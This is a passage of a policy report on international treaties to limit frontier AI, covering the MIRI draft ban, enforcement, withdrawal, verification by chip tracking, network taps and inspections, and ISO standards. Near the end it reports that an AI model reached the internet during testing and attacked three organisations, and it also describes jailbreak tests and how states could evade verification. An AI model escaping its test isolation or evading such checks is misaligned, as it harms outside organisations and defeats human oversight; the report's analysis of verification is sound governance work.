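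This is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that authorities could keep track of the key researchers, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers and monitor where they work. However, some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea would be very hard to find. The draft mainly restricts training and leaves the use of existing models alone, on the judgement that the models of August 2025 could not do much to speed up AI research. By 2026, models were helping to build their successors, so a treaty written now would probably need to provide for checks on what models are doing as well as on how companies train them. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring what models do would be more invasive and might prove impossible.

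### What the parties would give up

People could keep using existing AI models but would have to do without better general-purpose ones. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. A reader who puts the risk much lower, or who expects better models to bring large medical or economic gains, could reasonably reject this trade-off. The same comparison, between the value of winning and the harm from disaster, determines whether restraint is stable in the game models. Under the draft, the halt would end only after years of success in controlling AI and wide expert agreement that the methods work, so the gains could be a long way off.

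The United States would also give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under the treaty, the lead would not vanish at once, because both countries could keep running their existing models and the United States has far more chips to run them on. But it could no longer extend the lead by training bigger models, so an American president who believed that the next model could be both safe and decisive would have little reason to sign. China would give up less, since the treaty would freeze a race it is losing, but it would also accept a permanent American advantage in chips unless the Council let it build more.

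Joining would bring benefits too. Parties could buy and keep AI chips, while the treaty would generally deny chips and chip-making equipment to everyone else. Companies in non-party states could still rent monitored chips located in a party state. Joining might suit a country without a frontier developer, because it would keep access to existing AI and give up only frontier development, which it was not doing.

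### Enforcement, up to air strikes

If one party suspects another of a violation, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council can then demand more monitoring, make the state surrender hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against any state, including one that has not joined, if there is credible evidence that someone there is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Parties may take them only as a last resort and, except in an emergency, only after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons, spare civilians where practical and stop once the threat has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

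Any of these actions could start a war, because a state outside the treaty has not promised to tolerate an attack. The draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. The attacker would also judge the evidence before acting, and the Council would review it only afterwards. If the attacker sat on the Council, a finding against it would need the attacker's own vote.

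Scher and colleagues reply that governments would act against such a threat whatever the treaty said, and that written rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. That is plausible when the offender is a weak state with one conspicuous data centre, but much less so between nuclear powers. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would be under great pressure to break its promise not to retaliate, and if both sides expected that, the threat would deter neither of them.

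Some supporters of a ban rely on milder penalties. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter states outside the treaty. These measures carry less risk of war, but they work slowly. A state that needed only months to finish its model could accept the sanctions and carry on.

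### Starting with smaller steps

Because no government is ready for the full treaty, the MIRI draft includes a six-stage path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. After that they would negotiate limits and test the inspection methods on each other. The treaty itself would come at the fourth stage, followed by research on controlling superintelligence at the fifth and superintelligence at the sixth.

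The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI hotline. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026), who teaches law at Seoul National University, argues that emergency arrangements may be the most that rival governments can agree on for now, because a comprehensive agreement could take years.

A slow start carries risks, however. In Persuasion, Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. By the threefold estimate, a treaty that took four years to negotiate would need limits 81 times lower than one agreed now to have the same effect. The early stages make sense if they shorten later negotiations, for instance by settling how inspections work, but much less sense if they give governments an excuse to put off the limits.

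### Milder treaties

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could keep training large models unless tests showed an unacceptable risk. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. Above it, they or other public bodies would examine each model during training, with access to at least some of its inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

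This design avoids some of the objections to the MIRI draft. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be legal if the model passed, so the world would forgo fewer benefits, and the leading country could keep its lead. But the design depends entirely on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot certify a system as safe.

When test results are unclear, what happens depends on who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti thinks that evaluators should have to show danger, with tests realistic enough to convince the public. One such test would be a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe, although they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. An ambiguous result would let training continue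 under Righetti's rule but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's. Since most results are ambiguous, the conditional treaty could become almost as strict as a ban under their rule.

Under the conditional treaty, each government could also influence the judgement of its own companies. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. The American institute would then decide whether an American developer had to pause during a race with China. States would need some way to challenge a lenient verdict, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could at least inspect sites.

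#### An international agency

Other proposals start with the institution, and often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that AI needs a dedicated body of this kind, and notes that in July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose one. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments should also draw on their experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that states must urgently begin legal work together in response to warnings from the heads of AI companies.

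States can set up an agency before they agree on what to forbid. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the treaty that widened its inspection role came 12 years later. An AI agency might likewise begin with research and advice, but it could restrain a developer only after states gave it rules to apply.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which the agency would certify countries whose regulation met international standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. National regulators would still oversee the companies, and exclusion from markets would replace military force as the means of enforcement. This could put strong pressure on smaller economies if both the United States and China took part. It would do much less to restrain either of them, since each has a large home market and its own developers.

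A more ambitious version would give an international laboratory the sole right to train the largest models. In a draft by Tolga Bilge, a joint laboratory would do all training above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would replace the race with a shared project and keep some of the benefits. Finke doubts that states would create an organisation that might become powerful relative to any one of them. The treaty drafted by Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory.

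#### A framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer this design because separate treaties on safety, research and the sharing of benefits could overlap or conflict. States could make firm commitments where they agree and looser ones where the science is unsettled. Villalobos and Maas warn that such a convention could be too broad to achieve anything, so they recommend listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them.

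The ozone treaties followed this order. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that and would reverse it, with states accepting limits on training at once and settling the conditions for lifting them later. This protects against delay in the negotiations, but governments would have to accept a limit before knowing what would end it.

### How a treaty comes into force

Agreeing on a treaty's text does not bind any state to it. A state usually signs first and ratifies later, after whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. A state that has signed but not ratified need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

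Most treaties specify how many ratifications they need to come into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty that does not specify how it comes into force does so when all the negotiating states have agreed to be bound. The MIRI draft sets several deadlines that run from its entry into force but has no clause on what would trigger it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, any country at the negotiations could delay the treaty by not agreeing to be bound.

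A treaty that needs few ratifications can enter into force quickly, but perhaps without the states that matter most. Naming the states that must ratify solves this problem but gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states, including the United States and China, and has never entered into force. An AI treaty with 50 members would cover hardly any frontier developers if the United States and China stayed out. An AI treaty would therefore probably have to require both countries to ratify and name few others.

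### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has already produced a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024). Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China took no part in negotiating it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

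The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must apply its principles, such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a party can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

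The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier risks. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for months largely outside the convention. The convention sets no compute threshold and does not require testing for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks.

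Parties to the convention have to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. A government could use these duties as a legal basis for rules on frontier models. But the convention leaves that choice to each government, and a government that did nothing about superintelligence could easily argue that it had complied.

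### How states leave

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty as the treaty's terms allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. Finke suggests this ground might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

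Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The MIRI draft copies this clause and adds a 12-month notice period, during which the departing state must give up its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or destroy them under supervision. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues want these rules to prevent a country from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving with it. But a state that has decided to race ahead on AI is unlikely to hand over its chips first, and other parties would then have to choose between using force and letting it leave with them. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

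Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to match the treaty's members and start building a data centre for them. If members had to wait more than four months before resuming training, that country could overtake them while they were still bound. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

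A 12-month notice period gives the remaining parties time to respond to a member that leaves in order to race. A four-month period gives members time to respond to an outsider, but a member that wanted to race could prepare in secret, give notice and start training legally four months later. Finke's figure also assumes a compute limit high enough that reaching it takes a very large data centre. Reaching the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 1,000 chips running for one month, and an outsider could set those up much faster. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

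### When to relax the limits

A treaty may also end because it has worked. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified what it had to achieve before it could end. An AI treaty needs such a condition more than most, because its members would expect large economic gains once they could safely resume development.

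People would try to manipulate any condition for ending the treaty. Companies that stood to profit would work to satisfy the condition's wording, whether or not the risk had fallen. If the treaty lifted its limits after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. A quiet period would also reveal little about the more powerful models that developers would build next. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has no connection with safety, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race.

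Conditions based on safety research would be more accurate, but they are difficult to write down. One option is to require that a capable model withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which hired attackers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and none broke through on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke through on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. Other options are to require mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, or a full account of the internal features that explain its output. Many developers consider such proof out of reach, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an account is complete.

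Finke therefore recommends that states postpone the decision. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions and would then raise the compute limit in steps as developers met them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

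That last rule favours any government that wants the limits to end. A government that preferred to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the treaty to expire, without violating it or invoking extraordinary events. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase might require only the agreement of a chosen group of parties. This would stop a small state from obstructing the others, but the United States and China would both insist on belonging to the group.

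## How compliance with limits on AI could be checked

A limit on training restrains two rivals only if each can check whether the other is complying. The verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, must find out where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is running secret sites or research projects. Under most proposals, companies and governments first declare their large chip clusters and what they run on them, and the verifier then checks whether the declarations are true and complete.

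*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides verification into four checks: that each declared job ran as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no large cluster is missing from the declarations. A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. The paper describes six "layers", each of which could in principle carry out all four checks alone: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

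Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s running for three months perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft. Their methods therefore suit a treaty with a higher limit better. Under a low limit, consumer hardware also matters. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s, so someone could match the MIRI draft's 16-chip cluster with about 50 of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce rules on hardware, excludes consumer cards and leaves their possible use in violations to further research.

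### Finding the chips

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so tracking can begin at the factory. Manufacturers would hand over production and sales records, every chip would carry a unique identifier, and inspectors would ask to see random samples throughout the chips' lifetimes. If 1% of the chips on a register have disappeared, an inspector who asks for 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, even if the register lists millions.

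A chip register is weakest at tracking chips sold before it began, including those that smugglers have already taken into China. Inspectors could trace some of these older chips, but a small fraction of the untraced ones would be enough to violate the limits.

Signals from a chip could also help to verify its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a test in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the chip may be far away or on a poor connection. The test also works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. A more intrusive proposal is to order owners at short notice to send back particular chips. No export control system uses either method yet, though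 both could work with existing technology or legal frameworks. Using them against smuggling would show how well they work before a treaty depended on them.

### Looking for hidden data centres

States can search for unregistered computing clusters without the suspect's permission by using satellite images, electricity data, intercepted communications and informants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups these methods as "national technical means" and distinguishes them from methods that need access to sites or special rules for hardware. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have authorised such monitoring and forbidden the parties to interfere with it.

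Large data centers are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and infrared images can pick up the waste heat. A cluster of 1,000 is harder to spot because it needs only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Developers can also spread training across several smaller sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers, useful mainly for deciding where to send inspectors.

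Inspectors can count chips and trace power cables. They could also borrow methods from nuclear safeguards, such as installing cameras that show signs of tampering or visiting a data centre during construction to check for hidden rooms. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the IAEA's methods to see which could apply to AI. However, inspectors need to know where a suspected site is and have the right to enter it, and under the MIRI draft either member of the Council could refuse them entry on its own territory.

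### Checking what the chips are doing

After inspectors find a data centre, they still have to work out what it is being used for, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model.

One way to check compliance is to repeat part of a model's training. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. A developer would keep these copies with the code and data, and give the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if they were changed. The verifier would later pick random stretches of training between two saved copies, repeat them on computers it trusts, and compare the results. If 5% of the stretches are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%.

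Re-running the training is not a conclusive check. Two runs of the same training can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the verifier must allow for small differences. A dishonest developer might also construct a record that passes the comparison without having done the training. Researchers have proposed further tests, such as checking whether the model has memorized the data it was supposedly trained on most recently, but they have run few experiments on how reliable these tests are.

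Mathematical proofs could replace re-running the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) concludes that proving every step takes a lot of computing power, while fingerprinting the computation takes much less. It also warns that a valid proof of a model's output does not show that the output came from a large model.

Even a perfect record covers only the work that the developer declared. To find out whether the chips did anything else, the verifier can compare the hours they were running with the hours the declared work should have taken:

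chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak, that run needs 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the MIRI limit. But if the chips achieved only 31% of peak, the declared run would have used all 7.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve from below 1% to about 90% of peak, depending on the work and the hardware.

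Power meters and other sensors can help narrow down what a chip is doing, because different kinds of work leave different patterns in its electricity use, but they leave a margin of error that could hide a small violation. This matters most for a treaty that lets people use existing models but not train new ones. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, checks would slow secret training substantially only if they did at least one of three things: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-compute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the capacity of the channel carrying them remained for hidden data. Its author knew of no prototype that could do any of these.

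#### Network taps

Chips working on the same training run constantly exchange data, and a device on the cable between them, called a tap, could record a sample. The verifier would then check whether the traffic matches the declared work. The main difficulty is the volume of data, since a connection between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in 10 seconds. A tap therefore has to keep random samples or fingerprints. Connections between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Taps between servers are easier to fit but miss what happens inside each server.

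Both sides also have to trust the network tap, since it could leak the owner's secrets to the verifier or give the verifier false data on the owner's behalf. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would capture all traffic in and out of a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a recent blueprint for verifying frontier training lists building taps that keep up with full network speed as an open problem.

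#### Security features inside the chip

Many chips already have "secure boot", which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. A stricter version would require the chip to obtain a new digital licence periodically, and would slow or stop the chip when the licence expired. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a licence-checking circuit of about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

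The circuit is small but hard to trust. The United States would have to rely on security features in chips that Chinese companies designed, and China on those in American chips. Such features have a poor record so far. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A licence system would also let whoever issues the licences shut down another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

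### Why research is harder to check than chips

The MIRI draft would ban some research as well as large training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to monitor the research ban but is uncertain how well they would work. The central problem is that much of this research needs little computation. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had each required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP of total computation. At the illustrative price used earlier, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,400. Work at this scale is well below the draft's thresholds, so the researchers would not have to declare their chips or seek approval for the run.

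Several things would make limits on AI research less difficult to enforce. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure an idea works need more chips, which makes them easier to notice. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the tens of thousands. Most would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Inspectors could also check the code for every large training run at a declared site for unfamiliar methods. This would keep anyone who made a secret discovery from using it on the biggest clusters, though it would not prevent the discovery itself.

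At companies that already do similar work, automated tools could scan code and experiment logs for banned research. Resident auditors could also monitor the work on site, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and one that will get harder as AI takes over research. A secret project today needs skilled people as well as chips. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, such a project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model, which is much harder to find than people are.

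### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models, and these lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres. A treaty could offer whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

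A government that wants to cheat might monitor its employees' calls and computers. Baker and colleagues suggest regularly sending staff to an office that the verifier controls, where everyone stays for the same length of time so that nobody stands out by going. Interviewers could show engineers the part of their employer's declaration that covers their own work and ask whether it is correct. An engineer who is unaware of any violation might still notice that the numbers are wrong.

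These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how often they would succeed. A state could confine the project to a small group of carefully chosen people, and automation will make such groups smaller. Relying on interviews also gives governments a reason to develop better lie detectors. Scher includes lie detection among the 28 options, while Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

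### How independent layers combine

Suppose a network tap, a power sensor and a whistleblower programme each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%. In the single-round race described earlier, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty had to reach 1, so the necessary penalty falls from 2 with one method to about 1.14 with all three.

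Their failures may be correlated, however. Suppose that in one case out of five the violator uses a small, loyal team at an undeclared site, and all three methods miss it. If each still catches half of all violations overall, it must catch 62.5% of the remaining cases. The combined rate is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) ≈ 0.76,

or 76%. If the three methods always failed together, the rate would be 50%, no better than using one of them. Mixing technical and human methods helps to keep failures independent, because someone who tampers with a sensor usually needs engineers, and engineers can report it.

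The combined detection rate applies to only one way of cheating. If the layers catch 87.5% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a rational cheat will build a hidden site, and the penalty needed to deter this rises above 3. A fourth sensor at declared data centres would not improve detection at hidden ones.

Using more verification methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent methods wrongly flags an honest country 5% of the time, at least one will do so 14% of the time. A treaty therefore needs a response milder than sanctions. Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification, then investigating more closely, running more intrusive tests and, in extreme cases, temporarily shutting down the suspect clusters.

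### Inspection and secrecy

The evidence that would prove compliance, such as a model's weights and training code, is often what a developer most wants to keep secret. The verifier also has reason to keep its tests secret, because a test for biological weapons knowledge may contain dangerous information, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass.

The usual way to protect confidential data during an inspection is to have a computer process it and give the inspectors only the result. With confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, both sides agree on a program, each supplies encrypted data, and the chip runs the program and signs the result, which could be just a yes or no. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code they had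 all inspected, using data they kept private from one another. Harack thinks this approach could already work at scale for commercial models, but would not trust it to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre, guarded by both sides, for the most sensitive cases. A country would run its computations at home on hardware that fingerprints them. It would later bring the data to the neutral site, where the fingerprints would show whether the data was the right data. The agreed tests would run there without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Each side would have to make sure that the building and its equipment were free of hidden transmitters and other tampering.

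AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for any of this. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and be allowed to read internal messages, code and computing logs. Companies already keep most of these records. The article accepts that trade secrets would leak but argues that they already do, through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. It compares the plan to the Russian and American inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases.

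The comparison is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one, but may learn how to train a laboratory's model by reading its code. Existing leaks also reveal only some of the laboratories' secrets, and opening the laboratories would reduce the extra time that tighter security gave the leader in Gan's model. The leader, which today is the United States, would lose the most from whole-lab inspection. Such inspection might still be acceptable in an emergency, or under a treaty that banned further progress, which would make technical secrets less useful. It would not reveal undeclared laboratories; for those, the article relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data.

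### What exists in late 2026

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, satellite images, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Long used in other fields and available now | Small sites and small, loyal teams |
| On-site inspection | Possible as soon as states grant access | Exposes secrets |
| Chip location by response time; short-notice return of chips | Proposed, and possible with existing technology or rules | Says nothing about what the chips are doing |
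| Confidential computing | On sale in recent chips; tested with the British institute | Not designed to resist a major state |
| Partial re-computation with network taps | Prototype on one rack of servers | Full-speed taps and tests for false records |
| Power sensors that account for all computing | Research on components | Margin of error |
| Tamper-proof chips or servers that refuse banned work | Designs and early research | Hardware security; existing chips |
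| Neutral data centre | On paper | Both sides must trust the building and equipment |

The information on prototypes comes from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds them. Amodo is testing re-computation and network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A start-up called Lucid Computing has fitted verification equipment to H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. Checking one rack is much easier than checking a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner has a government's help in cheating.

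Baker and colleagues judge that the human layers of verification could give some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They propose starting with development and pilot projects, followed by test attacks by world-class security experts and then mass production. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data centre computing as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then.

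Funding for this work has been small so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the main family of hardware proposals, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for related work. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

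The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation and does not call for a slowdown now. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that any collective slowdown would need checks between companies as well as between countries. IFP has since recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical skills to carry them out.

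Delay makes verification harder. If serious work on it began now and took five years, it would end in late 2031. By then, at the rate of algorithmic progress the MIRI draft assumes, 16 H100s could take about a week to train a model that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system could keep a given level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same capabilities.

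## How technical standards are written and how they gain force

Governments can compare training runs only if they count operations the same way, and safety tests only if laboratories run them the same way. Most industries settle such details in standards bodies. For AI, the main one is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), known as JTC 1/SC 42. The two organisations set it up in 2017, and about 40 countries take part in its votes, including the United States and China.

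### From proposal to publication

Each country has one vote in SC 42, which its national standards body casts. These bodies also nominate the experts who write the drafts. Companies have no vote, but many of these experts work for technology companies. Organisations such as the OECD can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. The participating countries normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Work goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five promise to supply experts. A working group then writes drafts and collects comments until the committee reaches consensus. Under ISO's rules, consensus requires that no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, but it does not require unanimity.

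The finished draft goes to all the national members for an enquiry, which allows eight weeks for translation and 12 for voting. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. For example, if 30 participating countries vote 21 to 9 in favour and ten other countries all approve, the draft passes with 70% support among participating countries and 22.5% of all votes negative. If two of those ten vote against it instead, the negative share rises to 27.5% and the draft fails. A draft that passes but still needs technical changes goes to another vote, lasting eight weeks. No single government can block a standard under these rules, whereas either the United States or China could block any decision of the Council in the MIRI draft.

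ISO's default schedule allows three years from the approval of a project to publication, and members review each standard at least every five years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 27-fold in three years. A compute threshold in a committee's first draft would probably be obsolete by publication. SC 42's best-known standards cover vocabulary, risk management and company procedures, which become outdated more slowly.

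### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and put people in charge of carrying it out. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It must then decide how to deal with the risks, state which of 38 listed controls it uses and explain why it leaves out the others. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct failures.

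An independent certification body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. This kind of checking, whether by testing, auditing or certification, is called conformity assessment. The auditors read documents, interview staff and check whether the organisation follows its own procedures. They do not test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the standard has no pass mark for such a test. A company that releases a model able to complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks could earn the same certificate as one whose model completes 1%, if both had documented their criteria and kept to them.

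Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in 2026 the company's Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake. An audit can confirm that a company has a procedure for isolating models during tests, but not that the isolation will hold for every model and configuration.

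The EU's AI Act requires some companies to have a quality management system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 would meet this requirement and ruled it unsuitable. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act have different aims and define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, so a scandal that drives away customers is a risk even if nobody gets hurt. In the AI Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm.

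### How a voluntary standard gains force

A government can require companies by law to follow a standard. If the law names a particular edition, the duty stays the same until the government changes the reference. When the law refers to the current edition instead, the standards committee can in effect change the law by revising the standard.

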